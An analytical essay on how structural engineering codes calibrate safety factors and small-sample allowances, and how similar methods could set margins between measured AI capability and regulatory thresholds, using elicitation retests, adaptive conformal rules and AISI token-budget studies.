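CSA Group's *Steel Structures for Buildings* explains that the factors in Canada's standard for steel buildings were also calibrated to past practice, in this case the 1969 standard, and that using different factors for different loads made the level of safety more uniform. According to *Limit States Design of Steel Structures in Canada*, engineers could use either the new standard or the old one for ten years, and put up buildings of as many as 40 storeys, before the national code dropped its reference to the old one in 1985.

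### The US load factors of 1980

The US project was larger and is better documented. Ellingwood and three other specialists worked at the Bureau in the summer of 1979 to develop load factors that would suit every common building material. They calculated β over a 50-year period for typical members that met the rules then in force.

| Design under the 1979 rules | Main variable load | β |
|---|---|---|
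| Brick wall, inspected during construction | People and contents | 7.4 |
| Brick wall, not inspected | People and contents | 4.7 |
| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | People and contents | 3.6 |
| Reinforced concrete beam in bending | People and contents | 2.8 |
| Steel beam in bending | People and contents | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | People and contents | 2.0 |
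| Steel beam | Wind | 2.1 |
| Steel beam in Boston | Earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles | Earthquake | 1.5 |

Taken literally, these indices give implausible chances of failure, below one in ten trillion for 7.4 and about one in 15 for 1.5. The brick walls are less safe than their index implies, because the model leaves out risks such as gross errors in construction. The Bureau also thought the low figures for wind might be misleading, since cladding and neighbouring members share the load in ways that were left out of the calculation.

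The Bureau chose targets of 3.0 for designs in which the main variable load is snow or the weight of people and contents, 2.5 for wind and 1.75 for earthquakes. It considered these representative of existing designs, which the profession generally regarded as satisfactory for the most common combinations of loads. It did not try to derive a target from the value of the lives at risk or the cost of making buildings stronger.

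It then searched for the factors that came closest to the targets across many combinations of loads. For each combination, it took the difference between the strength that a proposed set of factors would require and the strength needed to hit the target exactly, squared it, and weighted it by how common the combination was. Requiring too much strength therefore counted against a set of factors as much as requiring too little by the same amount. The weights were the authors' best estimates and were not based on extensive data, but the results were not very sensitive to them.

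The Bureau also adjusted the results to make them acceptable and easy to use. The best factor for dead load, the weight of the structure itself, was about 1.10, but the Bureau used 1.2 because it doubted that engineers would accept a factor so low. It also wanted the same factor for snow as for people and contents. With the dead load factor fixed at 1.2, the best match for steel beams was a factor of 2.10 on people and contents and 0.96 on strength. The Bureau settled on 1.6 for people and contents, which goes with about 0.78 on strength.

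For a steel beam whose variable load is twice its dead load, the rounded factors and the best-fitting ones require the same strength to within 1%. If the variable load is only half the dead load, the rounded factors require about 9% more strength than the best-fitting ones.

With the Bureau's illustrative strength factor of 0.85, representative steel beams had indices between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 before. Designs changed only slightly, with a typical roof beam needing 4% more bending capacity than under the old rules and a typical floor beam 4% less. The national load standard adopted the new factors in 1982, and they were essentially unchanged when Ellingwood wrote the retrospective about two decades later.

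This caution also left a suspected fault in place. The Bureau saw that designs governed by wind and earthquakes had lower indices than other designs, and listed responses ranging from showing that the calculations were too pessimistic to raising the load factors. It left the choice to the profession and kept the lower targets. In 1999 Ellingwood wrote that there was evidence US wind design should be more conservative, and explained that the original group had left the inconsistency alone to avoid endangering the whole reform. Matching past practice can bring outliers closer to the typical design without showing whether the typical design is safe enough.

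### The Eurocodes

The Eurocodes, the common European standards for structural design, also use partial factors, but set them more by experience and judgement and less by a single statistical exercise. Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, list five ways to set them: expert judgement, matching older procedures without using probabilities, choosing a fixed percentile for each load or strength, calculating a reliability index, and minimising the total cost of construction and expected failures. They describe the current European, American and Canadian recommendations as mostly a mixture of matching older procedures and choosing percentiles.

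The reasoning behind many factors is hard to recover. According to Nadolski and colleagues, earlier national standards often did not state their target reliability, and nobody knows whether they followed any consistent probabilistic method. The Eurocodes give standard values for loads and material properties but not the full distributions, so researchers have to infer those from background documents and earlier calibration studies. Without the original assumptions, a later committee can't easily tell how much of a factor covers random variation, how much makes up for a crude formula and how much was a compromise.

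The Eurocodes state a target reliability, unlike many of the codes they replaced. For a structure whose failure would have medium consequences, the target β is 3.8 over 50 years, a notional chance of failure of about one in 14,000. Nadolski and colleagues found that the recommended factors for steel structures provided less reliability than this in Central European conditions.

The shortfall arises partly because the Eurocodes simplify by applying the same basic factor of 1.5 to loads from people and contents, wind, and snow, although these loads vary by different amounts. Nadolski and colleagues recommend separate factors. Some older national standards were more precise. The Hungarian standard raised its snow factor from 1.40 to 1.75 as snow made up more of the total load, which suits light roofs better than a fixed factor does.

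Whether a design meets the target also depends on who does the calculation. Ellingwood designed the same steel members under several codes and calculated their indices with one set of statistics, mostly from North America.

| Code | β of an office floor beam | β of a brace that resists wind |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| United States | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Mexico | 4.1 | – |
| Eurocode | 3.4 | 4.4 |

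The Eurocode brace had a reliability index well above 3.8, mainly because the Eurocode's design wind force was about one and a half times the American one. Yet Nadolski and colleagues report that structures under wind and snow have often fallen below the European reliability target. Both results can be right because they involve different climates and different assumptions about how wind varies. They also show why ISO 2394, an international standard on reliability, warns engineers to interpret a failure probability only together with the model that produced it. The method was attractive because errors cancel, but that cancellation is lost when a committee takes its target from one model and calculates factors with another.

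### Hidden safety

The same loss can happen after a code is finished, when designers start to use better models. In *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022) use the term "hidden safety" for the extra strength that results when a code's simple formulas overestimate loads or underestimate strengths. Code writers rarely measured it. They didn't have to, because they matched new factors to old designs that already included it, and designers kept using the same formulas.

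A better model raises safety by reducing random error, but lowers it by removing the cautious bias that made designs stronger than they appeared. Suppose the standard formula overestimates wind load by 20%, and the code requires a strength of 2.0 times the calculated load. The true ratio of strength to load is then 2.4. With coefficients of variation of 0.15 for strength and 0.20 for load, as in the earlier example, the true β is 3.5.

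Now a designer replaces the formula with wind-tunnel tests that have no bias and reduce the variation in load to 0.15. The true ratio falls to 2.0 and β to 3.3, so the notional chance of failure more than doubles even though the designer knows the load more accurately. If the tests had reduced the variation to 0.10, β would have risen to 3.8. The designer can't tell whether β will rise or fall without knowing how large the hidden bias was.

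The Eurocode system, for example, assigns one design wind pressure to a whole zone, although the true pressure varies across it. Where the assigned value is too high, an engineer with local measurements can justify a lighter building. Teichgräber and colleagues propose compensating for the lost safety by changing the partial factors or the design values whenever a better model replaces the standard one. They note that most experts know of the problem but few publications mention it, and none had provided a general method for dealing with it.

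### What an AI regulator could match

The closest AI equivalent to a stock of accepted buildings is the set of models that developers measured, judged far enough below a threshold, and released without a known disaster. A regulator could record the gap between measurement and threshold in each case, estimate β for each using the same rough model of the errors, and adopt the typical value as a target for all developers.

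Suppose the gap is in points on a capability index and the errors are normally distributed. Then

β = (gap − expected error) / standard deviation of the error.

In a simplified example, two developers' models are expected to gain 7.6 and 14.5 points before the next assessment, the slower and faster rates used earlier. Growth is the only source of error, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the slower developer has been accepting gaps of 12 points and the faster one gaps of 16, their indices are 1.5 and 0.5. The faster developer would need a gap of 18.9 points to match the slower one's index.

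As with buildings, the regulator could compare developers' margins without knowing the spread of errors exactly. If the true standard deviation were 6 points, both indices would be half as large, but the faster developer would still need a gap of 18.9. The regulator could then ask the developers with the thinnest margins to explain them. The EU's AI Office could try this if companies reported their safety margins to it in comparable units.

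Other errors would not cancel. If the faster developer's growth were also twice as variable as the slower one's, that developer would need a gap of 23.3 points. If its models actually gained 22 points, the highest alternative estimate for Anthropic, a gap of 18.9 points would be about 3 points too small. Both are errors about how the new case differs from the old ones, which are the most likely kind when one company's progress has just accelerated.

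The method mainly needs a set of accepted gaps, and developers have recorded hardly any. The best-known exception is the 6x buffer in Anthropic's first policy, which left a factor of 1.5 for other errors after allowing for the maximum growth between tests. If those errors averaged zero on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5, the index would have been 1.0, meaning a 16% chance of exceeding the buffer. Anthropic later could not confirm that the buffer existed, so a regulator that copied the 6x would be matching an intention rather than an established practice.

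A released model also provides weaker evidence of safety than a standing building does. A 50-year-old building has been through decades of storms and heavy snow, and a collapse would be obvious. A model can cross a threshold unnoticed if nobody has tried to misuse the ability or if the harm takes time to appear. For example, a regulator compiling accepted decisions would have trouble saying whether Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of research speedup had succeeded.

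The record is also short. Thirteen successful decisions would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 21%, or an index of only 0.8. Showing an index of 3.0 by counting alone would take about 2,200 decisions without a failure. Engineers hadn't shown their indices by counting either, since the indices were notional, but they had a very large stock of buildings that had rarely failed over many decades. That gave them good reason to believe the old level of safety was tolerable, whatever its exact value.

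Past collapses also helped shape the old structural rules. According to NIST, structural engineering has progressed by learning from its mistakes more than most other engineering fields have. When a practice was too weak, some structures failed and committees could tighten the rules. AI developers' margins have not gone through such a process, and nobody should want them to for thresholds that concern mass-casualty weapons.

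NIST's retrospective also limits reliance on experience to technology that is "stable or evolves slowly". Canada's steel standard went through seven editions between 1924 and 1969, and some live loads in North American codes have not changed since the beginning of the 20th century. AI capability changes much faster. A gap that was adequate for earlier models may be a poor guide for later ones, because both the growth rate and the kinds of ability being tested can change before there are enough decisions to establish a typical practice.

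A target taken from past practice would also depend on the choices of the companies the regulator is supposed to check. If most of them had accepted thin margins under commercial pressure, the typical index would be low, and the regulator would officially approve it. The American code writers faced a milder version of this problem with wind, and they at least had a public committee where other groups could object.

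AI assessments could contain hidden safety too. As the virology results suggested, written tests seem to overstate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. A developer that compares written scores with a threshold for practical help may therefore have a larger safety margin than it states. If it switches to realistic laboratory trials and keeps the same stated margin, it will lose the extra margin.

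Better elicitation has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer requires a gap of 10 points, but its tests typically miss 3 points of a model's ability, so the true gap is about 7. If the developer improves the tests until they miss nothing and still requires 10 points, it will have become stricter without deciding to. A regulator that wanted to keep the old level of safety would have to lower the required gap to 7 points, which it could do only if somebody had run both the old and new tests on the same models.

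## How structural codes treat a component with few tests

A firm with a new kind of steel connector has no past practice to match, and it may be able to afford to break only three or four connectors before it has to state how strong they are. The European rule for this case makes the safety margin larger when there are fewer tests. It is in Annex D of *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British Standards Institution's (BSI's) edition of the Eurocode on the basis of structural design. BSI's amended text, *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), has the same factors for setting the margin, and there is now a newer edition, BSI's *EN 1990-1:2023+A1:2026* (2026).

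### A factor that depends on the number of tests

An engineer who has tested n specimens calculates their average strength m and standard deviation s. The characteristic value, a strength that only about 5% of the product should fall below, is then

m − k × s.

If the engineer has no other information about the spread, k is

k = t × √(1 + 1/n),

where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root covers the error in an average of only n results. The t covers the error in the standard deviation, which is more serious in a small sample. With three tests, there is a 22% chance that the calculated standard deviation is less than half the true one. With ten tests, the chance is about 1%. If the engineer already knows the spread from earlier work, 1.64 replaces t.

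The annex also has factors for a design value, which only about one specimen in a thousand should fall below.

| Tests | k for the 5% value, spread unknown | k for the 5% value, spread known | k for the 0.1% value, spread unknown | k for the 0.1% value, spread known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.31 | – | 4.36 |
| 3 | 3.37 | 1.89 | – | 3.56 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 1.83 | 11.40 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.80 | 7.85 | 3.37 |
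| 10 | 1.92 | 1.72 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| 30 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 3.44 | 3.13 |
| No limit | 1.64 | 1.64 | 3.04 | 3.04 |

Suppose four connectors have an average strength of 100 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 10. The characteristic value is 100 − 2.63 × 10, or about 74. The design value uses a much larger multiplier because four tests give very little information about a one-in-a-thousand specimen. It comes to 100 − 11.40 × 10, or −14, which is impossible for a strength. The annex allows the engineer to work with logarithms instead, which gives a design value of about 32, less than a third of the average.

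Engineers can usually avoid this penalty. BSI generally prefers that they calculate the characteristic value and divide it by a partial factor from the normal design rules, as long as the tests are similar enough to the situations that factor was meant for. The partial factor covers the gap between the 5% value and the 0.1% value, so the new tests don't have to. AI developers have no such factor, so a developer that wants a failure rate of one in a thousand has to use the steep columns of the table.

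The annex also gives weaker assurance than the 95% confidence used earlier to calculate the figure of 59 past cases. BSI describes the annex's factors as almost the same as those for 75% confidence. With six tests, the annex's k is 2.18, compared with 3.71 for 95% confidence.

### What it is worth to know the spread

The factor for the 5% value is almost the same for one test with a known spread (2.31) as for five tests with an unknown spread (2.33). For the 0.1% value, the factor is smaller for one test with a known spread than for ten with an unknown spread. Knowing how much similar products vary therefore helps more than a few extra tests, especially when the tolerable failure rate is low.

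Engineers have long records of how much steel and concrete vary. *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration* (Sørensen, 2002) gives typical coefficients of variation of 5% for steel, 15% for the compressive strength of concrete and 15–20% for the bending strength of timber. An engineer with three specimens of a new concrete beam can take the variability of concrete from these records instead of estimating it from the three specimens.

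BSI says it is often better to use the "known" factors with a cautious upper estimate of the spread than to estimate the spread from the sample. With four tests, an engineer could overestimate the spread by 44% and still get, on average, the same margin for the 5% value as from the sample. For the 0.1% value, the estimate could be more than three times the true spread. Engineers who do use the sample must assume a coefficient of variation of at least 10%, so three specimens that happen to agree closely can't produce a tiny margin.

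If many earlier tests have confirmed the formula for a component's strength and shown a coefficient of variation of no more than 11%, one further test is enough to set the characteristic value, which is 70% of the result. With two or three tests, it is 80% of their average, provided no result differs from that average by more than 10%.

All these rules depend on earlier tests "in comparable situations", and BSI leaves engineers to judge which situations are comparable. The annex therefore reduces the number of new tests by relying on a reference class, which has the difficulties described earlier.

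Monti and Petrone (2016), in *Test-Based Calibration of Safety Factors for Capacity Models*, extend the approach to the formulas that predict strength. They compare each prediction with a test result, check that the errors are roughly normal and no larger for strong members than for weak ones, and then set the safety factor from the spread of the errors. If a few results fail the checks, the analyst may remove them. Removing them can be sensible when a laboratory has botched a test, but in a record of capability errors, the results that fit worst may be the surprises the allowance is supposed to cover.

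### Pooled wind records

Structural engineers have also had to set design loads from short records. A 50-year wind is a speed with a 2% chance of occurring in any year, so a weather station with 30 years of data has only a 45% chance of having recorded one. Peterka and Shahid (1998), in *Design Gust Wind Speeds in the United States*, therefore combined stations outside the hurricane areas into regional "superstations". They reported that the stations were statistically independent, so ten stations with 30 years of data each would count as one station with 300 years. Their analysis produced a new map of design wind speeds.

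Pooling reduces random error, but it also averages out real differences between places. In *Wind Speeds in ASCE 7 Standard Peak-Gust Map*, Simiu, Wilcox and colleagues (2003) argued that this had happened in the national load standard's wind map, which divided the contiguous United States into two adjacent zones. Many superstations, the groups of stations whose records were pooled, combined places with different geography and weather, and in 80% of cases their stations belonged to more than one superstation. Peterka and Shahid's approach assumed that the choice of stations had little effect on the estimates, but Simiu and colleagues presented case studies in which the choice mattered. They concluded that the map wasted material in some places and left buildings too weak in others. Wind force rises with the square of speed, so if the true design speed at a site is 10% above the regional figure,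 the force is 21% higher.

In *Maps of Non-hurricane Non-tornadic Wind Speeds With Specified Mean Recurrence Intervals*, Pintar, Simiu and colleagues (2015) made new maps to support the next revision of the standard. They fitted a distribution to each station separately and only then pooled information, by smoothing the results across neighbouring stations. To get more data from each station, they used every independent gust above a high threshold instead of only the strongest gust of each year. They kept 575 of 1,180 stations and treated thunderstorms separately from other winds.

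Pintar and colleagues still had to use judgement. The full correction for rough terrain made some stations look implausibly windy compared with their neighbours, so the team applied half of it. They also drew separate maps for three assumptions about the tail of the distribution.

An allowance pooled across AI developers would have the same weakness, as the comparison of Anthropic with Google DeepMind showed. Estimating each developer separately before combining the results would at least show the differences, but each estimate would rest on a handful of frontier models, far less data than the decades of gust records from a weather station.

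### Two weeks of trucks

The US design load for highway bridges came from a much bolder extrapolation. Nowak (1993), in *Live load model for highway bridges*, needed to estimate the heaviest load a bridge would carry in 75 years. Much of the automatic weighing data from American roads in the mid-1980s had errors of 30–40%, so Nowak used a 1975 survey of 9,250 trucks by the Ontario Ministry of Transportation.

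Nowak assumed the survey represented about two weeks of traffic. A bridge would then carry about 2,000 times as many trucks in 75 years, or 20 million. On a normal scale, the heaviest truck in two weeks lies about 3.71 standard deviations above the average, and the heaviest in 75 years lies at about 5.33. Nowak plotted the bending and shear forces that each surveyed truck would cause, then extended the curves past the data, from 3.71 to 5.33.

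The worst case for a two-lane bridge was two heavy trucks side by side, and the estimate of how often this happened also rested on assumptions. Observations suggested that about one truck in 15 crossed next to another. Nowak assumed that in one of every 30 such cases their weights were fully correlated, so a very heavy truck would have an equally heavy one beside it.

Nowak acknowledged that the surveyors had weighed only trucks that looked heavily loaded, which made the sample heavier than normal traffic, but that some of the heaviest trucks had probably avoided the weighing stations. Nowak also acknowledged that nobody could predict how trucks would change over 75 years.

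Sivakumar, Ghosn and Moses wrote in *Protocols for Collecting and Using Traffic Data in Bridge Design* that the model's 1975 data no longer represented American traffic, because trucks had become heavier, more numerous and more complex. They developed procedures for recalculating the load from recent measurements.

The extrapolation was less risky because truck weights have a short tail. In Nowak's model, the heaviest truck in two months has about 85% of the effect of the heaviest in 75 years, so multiplying the period by 450 adds only about 18% to the effect. Physics and traffic law limit how much a truck can carry, but no similar limit is known for how much capability a tester can miss. A curve fitted to a few small shortfalls therefore can't safely be extended in the same way.

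### A lower bound under scattered tests

Rocket designers faced the opposite problem, a margin that was too large. A thin metal cylinder under compression can buckle suddenly. In early tests, cylinders often buckled far below the load that theory predicted, sometimes at 10% of it. According to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), even nominally identical cylinders tested by the same researcher gave widely scattered results. Engineers therefore used a lower bound on the test results to set "knockdown factors". A factor of 0.65, for example, means a designer may count on only 65% of the theoretical strength.

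NASA published these factors in the 1960s, and engineers used them for the Space Shuttle's boosters and external tank. A line under all the data is simple and needs no assumed distribution, but its position depends on the lowest results, including those from the worst-made cylinders and the worst-run tests.

Hilburger describes a review of the old tests in *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies*. Two NASA publications from about the same time, with an author in common, recommended design factors of 0.75 and 0.65 for similar stiffened cylinders because they took lower bounds from different sets of tests. Two of the data sets behind the 0.65 factor had unexplained anomalies, and Hilburger recommended removing them from the design record. One of them had strengths about 20% below those from similar tests in the same facility. The lowest result in the other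 test programmes Hilburger lists for that factor is 0.86.

One fault in the old data could make the factors too lenient rather than too cautious. In some tests the skin between the stiffeners buckled before the whole cylinder did, which may have made the cylinder less sensitive to small dents. A factor drawn from those tests could be too high for a cylinder whose skin doesn't buckle first.

NASA now considers the old factors often too conservative for modern shells, mainly because they reflect outdated ways of making and testing cylinders. The 2020 revision keeps the traditional method but adds others that calculate a factor from the shape, thickness and loading of the actual shell. When engineers have measured these details carefully, computer models generally predict buckling loads to within 5% of test results. NASA could reduce the margin because researchers had traced the scatter in the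 tests to small dents and other deviations from a perfect cylinder, which explained most of the gap between theory and experiment.

An allowance equal to the largest elicitation shortfall on record would have the same weakness as the old factors, because one careless evaluation could set it for everyone. But a regulator would need good evidence that newer tests were better before discarding that evaluation.

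### Five elicitation shortfalls

Suppose a developer retests five recent models with the best prompts, tools and computing budgets available at the time of the original tests. The new scores are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These invented shortfalls average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2. An allowance has to cover unusually large shortfalls, so the developer adds k standard deviations to the average instead of subtracting them.

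| What the developer assumes about the spread | Allowance for a 5% failure rate | Allowance for a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, estimated from the five results | 7.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Known to be 2 points | 6.6 points | 9.7 points |
| Cautiously assumed to be 3 points | 8.4 points | 13.1 points |

The 18.7 points equal about 16 months of progress at the rate of the 13 reasoning records, and they cover only one of the three gaps. If the developer knew the spread was 2 points, the allowance would be about half as large. Even if the developer deliberately set the spread 50% too high, the allowance would shrink by more than 5 points. For the 5% rate, the three allowances differ by less than 2 points, so knowing the spread matters much less.

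The figures are also unstable. If the developer had stopped after the first four results, the average would have been 2.25 points and the standard deviation 1.26. The allowance for a 5% failure rate would have been 5.6 points, and the fifth model's result of 6 points would have exceeded it.

### Where steel specimens and AI models differ

The calculation is easy to repeat for AI, but BSI permits these methods only when the results come from an identified and sufficiently homogeneous population. A factory makes thousands of connectors to one specification, and an engineer can test a random sample of them. Five AI models, by contrast, are different products, and the allowance has to cover the next one, which doesn't exist yet.

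The five gaps between OpenAI's Pro models and the standard versions mostly grew from one release to the next. Annex D ignores this order and gives an allowance of 4.2 points for a 5% failure rate. But a straight line fitted to the five gaps predicts 3.6 points for the next one, with about a 19% chance of more than 4.2. For the model after that, the line predicts a gap above 4.2. Five cases can't establish that the trend is real, but an engineer who saw steel samples get steadily weaker would look for a cause before using Annex D's factors.

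The annex also assumes a normal or lognormal distribution, which is reasonable when engineers have measured a material's strength many times. Elicitation shortfalls may not follow either curve. Suppose testers usually miss about 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, but in one model out of 20 they overlook a technique worth 12 points. Five results would include no such case 77% of the time. The developer would then typically calculate an allowance of about 10 points, which is meant to fail for one model in 1,000 but would fail for about one in 20.

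A strength test also measures the load at which the specimen breaks, whereas elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. If the second round of testing recovers three-quarters of what the first missed, every true shortfall is a third larger than the recorded one, and the allowance of 7.7 points should have been 10.2. Annex D has a conversion factor for known differences between a test and real use, such as the effects of size and time. Engineers can estimate it from experiments on large and small specimens. Elicitation appears to have no comparable factor, because nobody can observe a model's full capability.

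The results may not be independent either, because the same staff would probably retest all five models and could miss the same technique every time. Close agreement among the five results would then look like evidence of a small spread, even though it came partly from repeating the same mistake.

Small samples are workable for concrete because the spread of results is already known, but for AI it is not. A developer could try to estimate it by retesting 20 older models, which would take one engineer about five to 14 months at the pace at which METR tuned its scaffolds. If the older models' shortfalls varied as much as those of the five recent models, the developer could estimate the spread from all 25 results while still taking the average from the recent five. The factor for a 0.1% failure rate would then fall from 7.85 to 3.8, and the allowance from 18.7 points to 10.6.

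This requires less than full comparability, because the average shortfall could change between generations as long as the spread stayed the same. But if shortfalls were twice as variable in the newest models, the allowance of 10.6 points would fail about 4% of the time instead of 0.1%, even if shortfalls followed a normal curve exactly.

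## Revising an allowance as releases accumulate

A developer that can't estimate the spread of its errors in advance can start with an allowance set by judgement and change it as results come in. Each release then adds to the record of "historical accuracy" that companies should take into account under the EU Code of Practice. One rule for adjusting the allowance requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed or how that distribution changes.

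### An adaptive rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adapted a method called conformal prediction, which builds a range from the sizes of past errors. The ordinary method requires past errors to be exchangeable with the next one. The adaptive version drops that condition and makes a correction after every observation:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

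Here α is the target, the share of assessments that a regulator is willing to see fail. α(t) is a working failure rate, which sets the allowance for release t at the 1 − α(t) quantile of the error distribution. err(t) is 1 if release t produces an exceedance and 0 otherwise. γ is the step size, which controls how strongly the rule reacts.

When an allowance holds, the working rate rises by γα, and the next allowance is slightly smaller. After an exceedance, the working rate falls by γ(1 − α), and the next allowance is much larger. With a 10% target (α = 0.1), one exceedance lowers the working rate as much as nine successes raise it.

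Suppose experts judge that the error C − M over six months is normally distributed with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 3. The regulator sets a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05. Six invented releases follow.

| Release | Working failure rate | Allowance (points) | Actual error (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 11.8 | 9 | Held |
| 2 | 10.5% | 11.8 | 7 | Held |
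| 3 | 11.0% | 11.7 | 13 | Exceeded |
| 4 | 6.5% | 12.5 | 10 | Held |
| 5 | 7.0% | 12.4 | 14 | Exceeded |
| 6 | 2.5% | 13.9 | 11 | Held |
| 7 | 3.0% | 13.6 | – | – |

After release 3, for example, the new rate is 0.11 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.065. Over the six releases, the allowance grows by almost 2 points.

The six errors average 10.7 points, so the experts' average of 8 was probably too low. Recentring their curve on 10.7 would give an allowance of 14.5 for release 7. The rule correctly moved to a more cautious percentile, but it could not move the experts' curve itself. An analyst can change both, and Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting the forecast at each step with the most recent data.

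The example needs a curve set by judgment because the percentiles can't be estimated from a short record. With 13 past errors, the original formula sets the allowance to the largest past error for every working rate from zero to 7.7%. If the rate falls below zero, the allowance becomes infinite.

### What the guarantee covers

Whatever process produces the errors, Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of failures in T assessments differs from the target by at most

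(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

For the six releases above, this limit is 0.95/0.3, or about 320 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. It starts to exclude some failure rates at the 22nd assessment and falls to 5 percentage points after 380 assessments, which would take 190 years at two a year.

A step size of 0.5 would reduce the 380 to 56. But a single exceedance would then lower the working rate from 10% to −35% and make the allowance infinite for the next eight assessments, so no model could pass, however low its score. The rule achieves its long-run average by following exceedances with periods in which another exceedance is impossible. In the example with the smaller step size, a third exceedance at release 7 would make the allowance infinite for four assessments.

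This is acceptable for the problems on which Gibbs and Candès tested the rule, which were daily stock volatility and county vote totals on election night in 2020. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed method failed to keep its 90% coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive one stayed close to it. They measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, and there have been far fewer than 500 frontier releases.

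*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee "weaker" than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. Gibbs and Candès also have a result about single steps, which is useful when the process changes slowly. If the correct working rate drifts by one percentage point per release, their bound allows the real chance of failure to be typically 39 percentage points from the target, even with the best step size and an otherwise ideal forecast.

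The rule is therefore poorly suited to cases where one exceedance could be catastrophic. With a target of 0.1%, one exceedance raises the allowance by as much as 999 successes lower it, so the rule relies almost entirely on events that the regulator wants never to happen. The size of an exceedance also has no effect on the revision. If the error at release 3 had been 30 points instead of 13, the next allowance would still have been 12.5.

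A regulator can use the rule more safely on models far below a threshold. If a model appears to be 40 points below, an error of 13 points exceeds an allowance of 12 but still leaves the model 27 points below the threshold. The developer can learn from such misses with little risk, provided that errors follow the same pattern closer to the threshold.

The rule also requires each result before the next step, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed results as an open problem. A model's full ability may become clear only a year after its release, when two or three more models have already been released.

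### Retesting with larger budgets

Developers can get more data without waiting for new releases by retesting older models with better methods. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of one such method, which is to give a model a larger budget of tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes).

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, using up to 100 tasks from each. Every model attempted each task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right.

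| Benchmark | Usual token budget | AISI's budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

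The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The size of a shortfall therefore depends on the budget the original testers used.

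The effect was larger in hacking. AISI tested ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For frontier models, the time horizon at 80% success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That increase is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the rate AISI had measured with the smaller budget, one doubling every 4.7 months.

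AISI also found that the number of tokens a task requires rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that distinguish the best models. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

If horizons double every 4.7 months at the small budget, they double every 2.9 months at the large one, and a sevenfold gap grows to twelvefold in six months. A developer that kept testing with 2.5 million tokens and applied a fixed factor of seven would soon have too small an allowance. It would do better to raise the budget or forecast the gap.

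These retests mainly help estimate the elicitation shortfall. They can also help estimate post-release enhancement, because as prices fall, many more people can afford a run that only a rich attacker could afford at release. To separate the two, a developer can retest each model once with the methods available at release and once with the newest ones.

The measured gains could be too small, since AISI used one simple scaffold. In some fields they could be too large, because AISI gave a model credit if any of its submissions, up to 999, was right. When AISI counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Counting the best attempt is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but less so for medical advice, where a novice may not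 be able to tell which answer is best.

The six models in the main study come from two families of three. If shortfalls within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the six models are equivalent to three independent cases under the earlier formula for effective sample size. The true number could be lower because all six used the same scaffold.

Old models can also become unavailable. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Of the other 19, some were no longer public, some needed major changes to their scaffolds, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Changing the tasks also makes the results harder to use for an allowance, because a model's score can change even when its elicitation has not. Using the same tasks in both tests avoids this problem.

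### Checkpoints and registered predictions

Developers can also score the checkpoints they save during training. These scores help set the growth allowance, particularly the part that covers a model's improvement between an early test and its release. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

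A developer could collect dozens of checkpoint scores in a few weeks, but each additional score would add little new information. If 20 checkpoints from one training run have errors with a correlation of 0.9, they provide about as much information as 1.1 independent observations. They can show whether scores rise smoothly during that run, but very little about how the next run will differ.

Registered predictions give better evidence about the whole error. Before each release, the developer would give a regulator a predicted score, a margin and a date for the later measurement. If the data are confidential, the developer could publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the prediction and reveal the text after the release. Comparing the prediction with the later score gives evidence about the growth allowance if the later measurement uses the same methods, and about all three components if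 it uses the best methods then available.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons is an example of a forecast with a stated date and percentiles. By March, Cotra had raised the estimate for the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100 hours. Because the January figures were public, readers could see that the estimate had changed.

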